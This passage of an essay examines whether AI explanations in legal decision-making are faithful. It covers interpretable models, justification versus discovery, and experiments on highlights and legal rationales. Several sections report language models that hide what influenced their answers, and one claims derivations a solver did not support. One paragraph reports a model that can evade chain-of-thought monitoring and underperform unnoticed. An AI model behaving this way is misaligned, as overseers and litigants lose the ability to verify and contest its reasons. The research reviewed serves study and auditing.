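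An experiment on this has to count acceptances of right and wrong recommendations separately. Suppose that without explanations the panelist accepts 80 of the 89 right recommendations and 5 of the 11 wrong ones, and that with explanations they accept 87 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The number of recommendations handled correctly rises from 86 to 89, even though the panelist now catches two wrong recommendations instead of six. They would also get 89 by accepting every recommendation. If an experiment found that explanations led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, it would refute the sceptics' conclusion for that task.

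### Reasons that a reader can check

Supporters can reply that a reason the panelist can check against the file, such as the date of the trademark, is useful even if the model never relied on it. Although Medvedeva and McBride are critical, they think people without lawyers need explanations grounded in law to make sense of a prediction.

Checking is a good defence against invented facts or citations but a weaker one against selective use of real ones, because both Tavelin rationales would pass the check. The reply works best when the legal question is narrow and the record contains the answer, such as whether somebody filed an appeal within 30 days. In those cases it is also hard to write a decent rationale for the wrong side.

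### Models that are interpretable by construction

Rudin's own proposal is to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read directly. Her main example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
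- otherwise, if there are more than three priors, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, an extra rule has to correct at least ten more cases to be included. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see that omission at once if the model were public.

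Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields because limited data often allow many models to predict almost equally well, and a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. She also offers a weaker rule, which would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, go further for criminal cases and would require the government to justify any use of a black box. They describe how a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its DNA software. The disclosure revealed accuracy problems, and the software later went out of use.

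Babic and Cohen also prefer interpretable models but think that they are sometimes less accurate, and that lawmakers should address this trade-off openly. *Stop comparing spells* concedes that, in medicine, an opaque model that saved more lives would seriously challenge the preference for interpretable ones, but it attributes many apparent trade-offs to too little investment in interpretable alternatives.

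Readable models can also mislead. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect them often find reasons that include irrelevant conditions. For example, the CORELS list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three priors, whatever their age or sex. But someone who reads down the list for a 30-year-old man with five priors sees him fail the two age rules before he meets the third, so his age seems to have mattered.

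### The problem of free legal text

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior offences. The Tavelin file consists of letters, certificates and screenshots, which a person or a program must first turn into features. Branting's two-stage model uses opaque classifiers for this step. Rudin's closest example is a project on New York's electricity grid, whose data included free-text repair tickets. Her team got its best predictions from simple models, but only after repeatedly reworking the data by hand. She also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and a similar method might work for paragraphs of a complaint.

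Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers have to verify any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". Many researchers considered attention weights inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

If no readable model can match a language model on whole case files, Rudin's stricter rule would permit the language model. The weaker rule would still be useful, because a court could see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model.

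### Testing the answers

Another alternative is to judge a system by its results. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead. Medvedeva and McBride consider pending cases the most dependable test of court predictions. Researchers would collect the material available before the decision, record the predictions, and wait for the judgments. A quicker test could use decided cases, if the model received only documents from before the decision.

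The provider of the Tavelin model could publish error rates from such a test. It should give them separately for complaints that succeeded and complaints that failed, because so few fail. A fluent rationale could not improve these rates, but they would measure agreement with panels, which are sometimes wrong. Many courts also publish too little of the material such tests need, as Medvedeva and McBride note.

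If the published figures showed that the model wrongly recommended a transfer in half of the complaints that panels denied, the panelist would have good reason to read the annexes before signing. The panelist would still have to find the price list without help.

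## The view that law needs justification, not an account of the model

Rudin and Branting distrust post-hoc explanations because these may misreport how a model reached its answer. On a third view, someone evaluating a legal output doesn't need to know how the model reached it. The panelist in the Tavelin dispute has to know whether the Policy and the evidence support a transfer. If they do, the order is legally correct whatever happened inside the model, and if they don't, even a perfect account of the computation can't make it correct. Lawyers developed this position long before such models existed, because judges had presented them with the same problem.

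### Discovery and justification

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished discovery, the process by which a judge reaches a conclusion, from justification, the process of showing that the conclusion is right. He imagined a scientist who announces a vaccine against cancer and says he found it by writing 1,000 chemical combinations on pieces of paper, putting them in a hat and drawing one. However ridiculous the method, only tests can show whether the vaccine works. Similarly, a judge's emotions or personality may have suggested a result that the written opinion then justifies.

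Wasserstrom was answering the legal realists, American writers who denied that judges reach their decisions by deducing them from rules. One of them, Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, reports in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he decided plain cases more or less offhand, but in difficult ones studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. In one patent case his hunch was that the device was a real invention, and he then worded his opinion to support that conclusion. Both sides accepted the result. Hutcheson credits the legal scholar Max Radin with a general account of the habit, in which a judge first feels that a case ought to go a certain way and then searches for a legal category that it will fit.

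A model that predicts first and generates reasons afterwards follows much the same order as Hutcheson. If courts accept his opinion, it seems inconsistent to reject the model's rationale merely because it came after the prediction.

But the comparison leaves out that a judge's search for reasons can change the result. Jerome Frank, another realist, wrote that a judge who can't find proper arguments for a first conclusion will reject it and seek another, unless he is "arbitrary or mad". A panelist writing the order in Tavelin's case, for example, might get as far as Orre's price list and change their mind. A system that fixes the answer "transfer" and then generates a text to support it can't revise its answer this way. Developers could imitate the judge's search, for instance by making the system draft a rationale for each outcome and withhold its recommendation when a separate check rates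 the rationales about equal.

The vaccine comparison is also imperfect, because the result of a clinical trial doesn't depend on how well the scientist writes. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, points out that a judge-made rule can't be checked against an independent fact. The rule succeeds if a consensus of lawyers endorses it and it survives appeal. A legal reason therefore passes the test if informed readers accept it. The sceptics complained that readers accept fluent reasons too easily, so the justification view needs evaluators who attack a rationale the way opposing counsel would.

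### Reasons without transparency

The sociologist Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, applies the distinction to AI. People explain a decision by reformulating it to answer what the listener asked, without disclosing their thought processes, let alone the connections between their neurons. Esposito thinks machines can do this too, however opaque they are. She adds that a judge's stated grounds are the legal reasons that justify the result, and that nobody takes them for a psychological account of how the judge reached it. She infers that an algorithm needn't describe its own processes either.

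HYPO and CATO already gave reasons of this kind. *Explanation in AI and law* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala, 2020) describes explanation as central to AI systems for legal reasoning from the start. Bench-Capon contrasts that tradition with a 2016 program that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 percent accuracy. Its only explanations were lists of the 20 most frequent words in a topic, ordered by the weight the model gave them. One list that counted toward a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, included "court", "January", "February" and "September". A lawyer could not argue from such a list, even if it describes the model correctly.

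Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021) want explanations that show how the decision follows from the law, rather than a statistical account of how an algorithm reached its prediction. In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, they add that the system must explain why it ascribed each legal factor to the case, not just list the factors. For the Tavelin file, that would mean explaining why a handwritten date does or doesn't establish earlier sales. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring advanced AI systems in general to give legally valid justifications, as human decision-makers must, partly because technical methods of explaining models are often unreliable.

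Esposito herself doubts that a machine's reasons can justify a legal decision. Legal arguments usually allow more than one reasonable reading, and a losing party contests a decision by arguing for a different one. Orre could say that "legitimate interest" covers a man who sold a few second-hand lamps. In Esposito's account, an algorithm only describes a series of formal steps, and the paradox is that the machine must explain "too much, and too precisely". Orre might find an error in one of the steps, but he couldn't dispute the interpretation, because the machine hasn't interpreted anything.

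She wrote in 2021 and drew her evidence on this point from formal models of legal argument. Large language models easily produce vague legal prose, so excessive precision is no longer the usual fault. The rest of her worry still applies, because a panelist who writes "legitimate interest" has a view of what it means and can defend it, whereas a model asked what it means generates more text, which may be inconsistent with what it wrote before.

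In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) apply the argument from contestability to generated reasons. They argue that litigants can't contest a system's grounds for generating a legal argument if they don't know why it did so. How much this matters depends on the case, as the following invented examples illustrate.

### A sound rationale and an improper cause

An immigration office uses a model to recommend decisions on residence permits. Applicants must send six monthly payslips, and if some are missing, an officer may either refuse the permit or ask for the rest. One applicant sends four. The model recommends refusal and gives the rationale that the rules require six payslips and the file contains four. Both statements are true. But if the office changes only the nationality on the form and runs the model again, the model recommends asking for the missing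 payslips.

The justification view is too broad, even as a statement of what law needs. It would work if the rules had left the officer no choice, because everyone with four payslips would have had to be refused, and the refusal would be correct whatever had led the model to it. But the officer did have a choice, and the rationale applies just as much to the people the model would have given a second chance. Discrimination cases commonly depend on whether someone was treated worse because of a protected characteristic, which is a question about causes. Under European data protection law, the Court of Justice similarly required the credit agency to explain the principles "actually applied" to CK's data.

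The officer can still deal with this one file without knowing anything about the model. They can ask themselves whether they would refuse any applicant who had sent four payslips and, if not, request the other two.

An auditor can't detect unequal treatment just by checking the rationales for refusals. Suppose 1,000 files have payslips missing, 200 of them from nationals of one country. The model recommends refusing 120 of those 200, or 60 percent, and 120 of the other 800, or 15 percent. All 240 refusals have the same true rationale, so reading them would not reveal the disparity. To find it, the auditor has to include the 760 files in which the model recommended a second chance despite the same gap, or rerun the files with the nationality changed.

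### A correct outcome with a bad rationale

Another applicant earns €1,200 a month. Parliament raised the minimum income from €1,500 to €1,800 last year, but the model's rationale uses the old figure. Her income is below both figures, so refusal is still the right outcome.

Hutcheson knew judges who made the soundest judgments, but higher courts that upheld their decisions hardly ever did so for the reasons the judges gave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes, however, that in American administrative law the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the decision-maker provided. An agency that adopted a model's rationale might therefore lose in court and have to decide the case again, even if its answer was right.

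Checking can catch the error if the officer asks where the figure gets its legal force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal answer must rest on a chain of official acts, including the one that enacted the provision and any that amended, interpreted, suspended or ended it. On this account, a system that returns the correct text but can't name those acts has failed to ground its answer. An officer who follows the chain will find last year's amendment. The amendment shows that the system's reasoning is wrong, but its recommendation may still be right, so the officer has to apply the new figure before deciding. In this case the applicant doesn't qualify, so an officer who rejected the recommendation along with its reasons would grant the permit by mistake.

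A test that counted only correct outcomes would score this file as a success. But if the model really applies the old threshold, it will wrongly recommend a permit for an applicant who earns €1,600. Bench-Capon showed in 1993 that a neural network can be highly accurate without having learned a complete set of accurate rules. A bad rationale for a right answer can therefore be an early warning of wrong answers in other cases. This is a good reason to grade reasoning separately from outcomes, as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) does for human rights cases.

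### Like cases decided differently

A second lamp maker brings a complaint that matches Tavelin's in every relevant respect, including a price list whose handwritten date predates the trademark. In Tavelin's case, the model recommends a transfer because nobody has confirmed the date. In the second case, it recommends denial because the complainant must prove all three elements and a document in its own annex counts against it. A different panelist handles each case and finds the model's rationale sound.

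The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick took up Wasserstrom's distinction in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978), and his version gives a way to criticise this pair. A decision has first-order justification if it follows from a valid rule and the proven facts. Rival decisions in the same dispute can both meet that standard, so he adds a second-order test, in which the judge states the competing rulings as general rules and decides which one to accept. Here the rules might be that an unconfirmed date has no weight as evidence, and that an unconfirmed date in the complainant's own evidence counts against the complainant until the complainant shows otherwise, and nobody can consistently apply both.

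MacCormick's version of justification is therefore strict enough to show that something has gone wrong, but only once someone notices the pair. Neither panelist has any reason to look for the other file, so only a person with access to many outputs is likely to notice.

### Whether a generated reason commits anyone

Bench-Capon describes what is probably the most serious difficulty for the justification view. A court that decides a case creates a rule meant to constrain later cases, whereas a learned model is derived from past decisions. If a judge writes that an unconfirmed date counts for nothing, lawyers will quote that sentence to her next year, and the losing party can ask a higher court to reject it. People could tolerate Hutcheson's hunches partly because he had to publish reasons and could then be held to them. A generated rationale reads like a judicial opinion but doesn't bind the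 model, which can generate one sentence today and the opposite tomorrow without anyone having to explain the change.

One answer is that a panelist who signs the rationale adopts its reasons as their own, so Orre can attack them in court like any others. This is convincing when the panelist has examined the rationale and agrees with it, but much less so when they signed after a quick reading. It also doesn't stop one model from supplying contradictory reasons to hundreds of panelists.

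Defenders can also reply that an auditor can test a model's consistency, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed comparing an explanation's rule with the model's predictions. To test the rule that an unconfirmed date counts for nothing, the auditor might write 200 versions of a domain-name file in which such a date is the only evidence of earlier trade and everything else supports a transfer. A model that followed the rule would recommend a transfer in all 200. If the model did so in only 130, the panelist would know not to rely on the stated rule as a guide to its behavior.

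The files need to differ in features that the rule treats as irrelevant, such as the respondent's country. Otherwise a model that ignored unconfirmed dates only for respondents from one country could pass a test in which every respondent came from that country. The auditor should also check the rule itself, since a model that applied a bad rule in all 200 files would get a perfect score.

This argument is about what auditors could do, but it is a good one, and in one respect it favours the model. In an afternoon, an auditor can have a model decide 200 nearly identical files, each as if it had never seen the others, which no judge could be expected to do. The result holds only for the version tested, so the provider would have to repeat the test after every update.

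The test doesn't replace an appeal. When a judge departs from her own earlier reasoning, the losing party can read both opinions and complain. But if the model fails the test on 70 of the 200 files, Orre won't benefit unless somebody tells him or the organisation that runs the disputes acts on the result.

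## Whether explanations show what the model relied on

The auditor with 200 nearly identical files compares the rule given in a model's explanations with the model's answers. Researchers have run many similar tests, mostly outside law. They remove something that an explanation presents as important, or add something that it ought to mention, and see what happens to the output. These tests cost much less than experiments with judges or lawyers because nobody has to decide a case. The results are direct evidence about the sceptics' claim that explanations misreport what the model relied on. They matter to the justification view only when the cause of an output matters, as it did for the applicant with four payslips.

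Highlights are easier to test than written explanations, because a program can delete a highlighted passage and run the model again.

### Scoring a set of highlights

Researchers commonly use two measures. Sufficiency is high if the highlighted passages alone keep the model about as confident as the whole text did. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses a lot of confidence when the highlighted passages are missing. Write p(x) for the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text, p(R) for its confidence on the highlights alone, and p(x∖R) for its confidence on the text without them:

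sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

A model gives some answer even to a blank page, so these numbers are hard to interpret alone. The normalized versions compare them with p(0), the confidence on a text with every word blanked out:

S₀ = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(0))

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − S₀)

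Suppose a model predicts a human rights violation with confidence 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on the highlights alone, 0.60 with the highlights removed and 0.50 on a blank page. Sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and S₀ is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so normalized sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.30, which also normalizes to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The full text raises the model's confidence by 0.40 over a blank page. The highlights alone produce three quarters of that increase, and removing them eliminates three quarters of it.

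A highlight can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If a file mentions the respondent's silence twice and the interface highlights only one of the sentences, the highlight may be sufficient, but removing it will change little because the model still has the other sentence. Highlighting the entire file would score a perfect 1 on both measures without helping the reader, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the highlights. Both measures also give the model unusual input, either disconnected fragments or a text with gaps, which may cause some of the drop in its confidence.

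### Highlights in human-rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) ran the most thorough legal test, using models that predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They first corrected the data. A widely used dataset from 2019 labelled 5,263 cases as "no violation", but only 1,143 of those labels were correct. In most of the other cases, the court had declared the application inadmissible and never examined its merits. In the rest, it had found a violation in words that the labelling program didn't recognize. In a similar dataset from 2021, 1,005 of 1,045 labels were correct. A model trained on the 2019 labels could do well partly by recognizing inadmissible applications. Even highlights that accurately showed what the model relied on would then partly show how it recognized inadmissibility rather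 than how it predicted violations.

The new dataset draws on about 390,000 records in the court's database and has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. For the experiment, Namazov and colleagues took equal numbers of each and trained LEGAL-BERT, a fairly small language model built for legal text. It reached an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1. Both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

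They then compared two ways of choosing highlights. MaRC gives every word a weight between 0 and 1, and the lower the weight, the more it blanks out the word. It adjusts the weights until the highlighted words support the prediction, the remaining words don't, and the highlights are short and mostly unbroken. ISR runs seven existing scoring methods on each case, including LIME, attention weights and a method that scores words at random. It tries highlights of different lengths and keeps the method and length whose highlighted words change the prediction most when removed. The table compares both with random highlighting and three of the simpler methods. Higher is better in every column except the last.

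| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1 on highlights alone | F1 without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Removing randomly chosen passages scores 0.45 on comprehensiveness, so ISR's 0.62 is less impressive than it looks, and ISR's sufficiency is hardly better than chance. MaRC does clearly better on both measures. But MaRC finds its highlights by optimizing almost exactly these two measures, and ISR selects text by the effect of removing it, which is close to comprehensiveness. Their scores therefore partly reflect what each method optimizes.

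The F1 and normalized sufficiency columns also lead to different conclusions about attention highlights. Given only these highlights, the model classifies cases almost as well as it does with the full text, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.77, yet their normalized sufficiency is about the same as that of random highlights. This can happen because F1 depends only on whether the labels are right, while normalized sufficiency depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the model's confidence in a correct label is 0.90 with the full text, 0.55 with the highlights alone, and 0.50 with a blank page. The label stays the same, but the normalized sufficiency is only about 0.13.

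Namazov and colleagues also ran a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), partly to stop the length of the highlights from affecting the comparison. They blanked out the same share of top-ranked words for every method, in both the training and test cases, and trained a new classifier on what was left. If a method ranks words well, removing only a few of its top-ranked words should make the new classifier much worse. Attention did best, and ISR beat MaRC, although MaRC had beaten ISR on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. One weakness of ROAR is that the retrained classifier is a different model. If two passages carry the same information and only one is removed, the new classifier can learn to use the other, even if the original never did.

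So a provider could truthfully advertise MaRC, ISR or attention as the better method, depending on which test it cited. The panelist in the Tavelin dispute could not use any of these figures to determine whether the dark shading on one sentence is right.

### What a legal expert made of them

The same team asked legal experts about ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on the right to respect for private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which article was at issue and that the court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this result. Expert B then read only the highlighted passages from each case, in three separate sets chosen by Expert A, MaRC and ISR. For each set, B judged whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one.

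ISR's highlights failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed on both in seven. B often couldn't make sense of them. Some were fragments such as "stated that, based", and others were dates cut in half. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a father in Spain was trying to get his children back after their mother had taken them to Hungary. One of ISR's highlights ends at the word "cancelled", just before the text explaining what the Hungarian Constitutional Court cancelled and why. Part of the reason was that nobody had properly evaluated the psychological effect on the children of returning to Spain. Expert A marked whole sentences about the family's life in Spain, the mother's move and the orders to return the children. Across the ten cases, Expert A marked less text than MaRC (3,959 tokens, or word pieces, against 5,183), and B found Expert A's passages far more sufficient.

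Expert B's ratings measure plausibility. If MaRC's highlights are also faithful, then the model predicts violations on grounds that no lawyer would offer, and an auditor can use the highlights to discover this. If they aren't faithful, they reveal little about the model, and the problem may be the highlighting method. Namazov and colleagues lean toward the first interpretation and conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts.

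Given the ROAR results and the way MaRC chooses its highlights, that conclusion seems stronger than the evidence for it.

The test was also harsher than ordinary use. A panelist would see the word "cancelled" shaded in a readable file and could read on to find the reason. Expert B saw only the fragment and was told not to guess the surrounding text.

These results come from only ten cases and one rating expert. If the ten cases were a random sample, seven failures would mean the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, so the difference between MaRC and ISR means little. The court also found a violation in all ten cases, so it is unknown how the highlights would look when the state wins. An earlier round of ratings gives some evidence that B was not unusually severe. The legal experts developing the guidelines rated individual highlights from five other cases,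 and a majority found support for the outcome in only 13 of MaRC's 159 highlights and 8 of ISR's 170. The team later dropped this measure because a single highlight conveys so little.

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, reached a similar result with far more cases. They trained the same kind of model to predict whether an applicant would claim a violation of an article and whether the court would then find one. They used two highlighting methods to score the paragraphs of the facts. For the 2,770 cases where they could identify which of these paragraphs the court cited in its ruling, they compared the scores with the court's citations. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Highlights from this model would be almost useless as a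 guide to what the court thought important.

Their other experiment altered the model's internal representation of a case so that a linear classifier could no longer detect legal concepts in it, such as the type of argument a party makes. If the model had been reasoning with these concepts, its predictions should have become worse, but they hardly changed. A more complex trace of the concepts may have survived, since the method removes only what a linear classifier can find. Still, this is better evidence against legal reasoning in the model than low correlations are, because the experiment doesn't use highlights, so a poor highlighting method can't explain the result. The model also recognized only 87 of 842 failed claims.

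Agreement with lawyers is an imperfect standard. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite work by Xu and others in which experts disagreed about which passages explained an outcome, so a model could rely on a passage that one expert would dismiss and another would accept.

### Language models in place of the expert

Namazov and colleagues paid thousands of euros for expert ratings of ten cases, so they tried using the language models Llama 3.1 (70B), Mixtral and Gemma 2 in place of Expert B. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

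Without example ratings, Llama's agreement with the expert on whether the highlights were sufficient was 0.40, Mixtral's was 0.22 and Gemma's was −0.03. On whether the highlights supported the outcome, their agreement was 0.29, 0.03 and −0.23, respectively. Showing the models four of Expert B's ratings improved Gemma's agreement but not Llama's, and with these examples no model scored above 0.30 on either question. With only 30 sets of highlights, nearly all the confidence intervals included zero.

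The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. In one setting, agreement on sufficiency was 0.87 between Mixtral and Gemma, but only about 0.2 between each model and Expert B. A developer who took agreement among several model judges as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. These were open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but showing that would require comparing them with more than one expert.

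### Hints in the question

Written explanations need a different test because the reasons they give may not correspond to any passage that a program could delete. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) summarizes their result as models rationalizing answers without disclosing what in the input had caused them.

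*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses several kinds of hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, hidden data that give the answer, grading code that reveals it, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorized access. A judge model checks the reasoning for any reference to the hint. This standard is generous, because a model could meet it by mentioning the professor, even if it claimed to have ignored him and still gave his answer.

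*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a hint that is closer to legal work. It tests a small model on 100 online posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A clear majority of readers had voted that they were. The hint is a sentence added to the prompt in which an expert takes the opposite view. The researchers drew only one answer with the hint and one without for each post. Because the model's answers vary at random, a change in any one answer could be chance. Repeating each question several times would separate the hint's effect from that noise.

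A reasoning model's chain of thought and its final answer can differ in what they disclose. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models:

- in 55.4 percent, only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint;
- in 0.5 percent, only the final answer did;
- in 11.8 percent, neither did.

In the remaining cases, about 32 percent, both the answer and the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases, and someone who also read the chain of thought would have missed it in about one in eight. An evaluator who gets a short rationale with a recommendation usually doesn't see the chain of thought.

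An explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful if the hint didn't affect the output. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that grade texts by adding irrelevant labels about the writer. On average, the models acknowledged these labels in 10 percent of their explanations on one dataset and 2 percent on another. They never mentioned the writer's gender, but gender had almost no effect on the grades, so there was little to disclose. With age, the models behaved as if seniority were informative but generally didn't give it as a reason.

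These results suggest that an auditor should read the chain of thought where the provider makes it available, though this may become less useful with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitor noticing, and could sometimes evade monitoring when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. None of the findings concern legal work, and a model that can hide its reasons on request won't necessarily hide them from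 a court.

### Legal tests that stop halfway

We know of no hint test of this kind on a legal task. Several legal benchmarks measure whether an irrelevant feature changes a model's decision, which is half of such a test. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, has a model judge whether a statement about a court decision is true, once with neutral wording and once with a leading instruction, and counts the judgments that change. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) changes facts that should not affect a case and runs each version separately. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds in American criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher toward defendants whose background was opposite to their own.

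The remaining step is to check whether the explanations mention the influence. Wu's experiment produced 432,000 decisions with rationales, so much of the material for this check already exists.

A version of this test would be simple to run on the Tavelin model. Researchers could take 100 files in which the model recommends denial and add a line to each cover sheet saying that the case manager expects a transfer. In an invented example, 22 recommendations switch to "transfer", only 4 switch when the added line is neutral, and 3 of the 22 new rationales mention the case manager. The line about the case manager would then account for about 18 of the switches, and at least 15 of those would have rationales that don't mention it.

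### Changing the law while keeping the facts

Sadhu and colleagues tested written legal reasoning by changing the law in the question instead of planting a hint. They told seven open models to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on and give a verdict. Then they kept the facts and replaced the authority. In one task, the models decided whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. In other tasks, they answered questions about the subject area of US Supreme Court cases or about clauses in confidentiality agreements.

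The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers, depending on the model and task. Their verdicts changed when the authority did much less often, in 30 to 77 percent of the human-rights and Supreme Court cases and 43 to 50 percent of the contracts. A model with 70 billion parameters had the highest rate on the Supreme Court task but a typical rate on human rights. An imperfect reproduction of a model trained for legal reasoning did no better than the general models as a group.

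An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran the test again on cases where the right answers differ, so a model that applied the named law perfectly would change its verdict every time. Five models changed their verdict in only 21 to 53 percent of these human-rights cases and 33 to 67 percent of the Supreme Court cases.

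But ordinary mistakes also lower the rate. If a model took each article into account but got 20 percent of its verdicts wrong, independently for the two questions, it would change its verdict in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of these cases. A model that guessed at random would change it in half of them. A rate of around 50 percent could therefore mean either that the model ignored the law or that it used the law but made many mistakes.

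Sadhu and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14 to 23 percent of human-rights verdicts, so some of the changes are due to instability. Two of the five models changed their verdicts more often when the researchers replaced the article with an invented authority that had no legal standing than when they replaced it with a real one. The team calls the problem unresolved. Each figure also comes from about 30 cases, and most differences between models are too small to be reliable.

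In a separate task, researchers changed the input without changing the question. Each model read an excerpt from an American judgment and picked the holding that fit from five options, and the researchers replaced the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe". This changed a model's choice in at most 22 percent of cases, and never for one model. The low rate shows that the models rarely needed the name, but not that they ignored the law. A lawyer might also make the same choice without the name if the excerpt already describes the rule.

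They also decoded each model's internal state after every sentence to try to see when it settled on a verdict. In the human-rights cases, no model settled before naming the authority, but this result was almost guaranteed because the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, as instructed.

The study does establish that a named authority is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it, at least when the prompt demands a name. Article 8 appears in the opening sentence whether or not it affects the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues also describe FACET, by Jambula (2026), which changes the facts of American tort cases and checks whether a model revises its account of which factors mattered. The models revised their accounts for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. If this holds generally, a model might list paid links as a ground for transfer because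 such lists always include them, even in a file where they made no difference.

### Formal reasoning without the solver

An explanation in formal logic looks like the best protection against vague reasons, because a program can check every step. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models really carry out such reasoning. The task is to classify a statement H against a contract clause P. H is entailed if P and not-H can't both be true, contradicted if P and H can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. For example, a clause may limit the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer might infer that the recipient can't use it for purposes the agreement doesn't state. Strictly, that inference is neutral, because the clause doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose.

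Each of five models translated the clause and the statement into formal logic. Wang and colleagues then ran the translation through Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. They also prompted each model to classify the case by running Z3 on its own translation, so the two results should agree.

The models' explanations often didn't show what they had relied on. A model would report an entailment or a contradiction as if it had derived one, while the solver Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It occurred in 15.3 percent of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 percent for Qwen when invalid outputs are excluded. They don't say whether the models could run Z3, but the output would mislead a lawyer either way. If the models couldn't run it, the prompt asked for something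 impossible, and a better system would either let the model call Z3 or have it say that it couldn't.

All five models' own classifications were nevertheless more accurate than Z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 83.0 percent of cases, against 74.5 percent when Z3 worked from Claude's translation. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 64.2 and 45.3 percent. The translations often left out assumptions or failed to run, and the models' informal judgment seems to have made up for some of this. Someone who wants to rely on the derivation would therefore have to use Z3's classification and accept more wrong answers than the model gives on its own.

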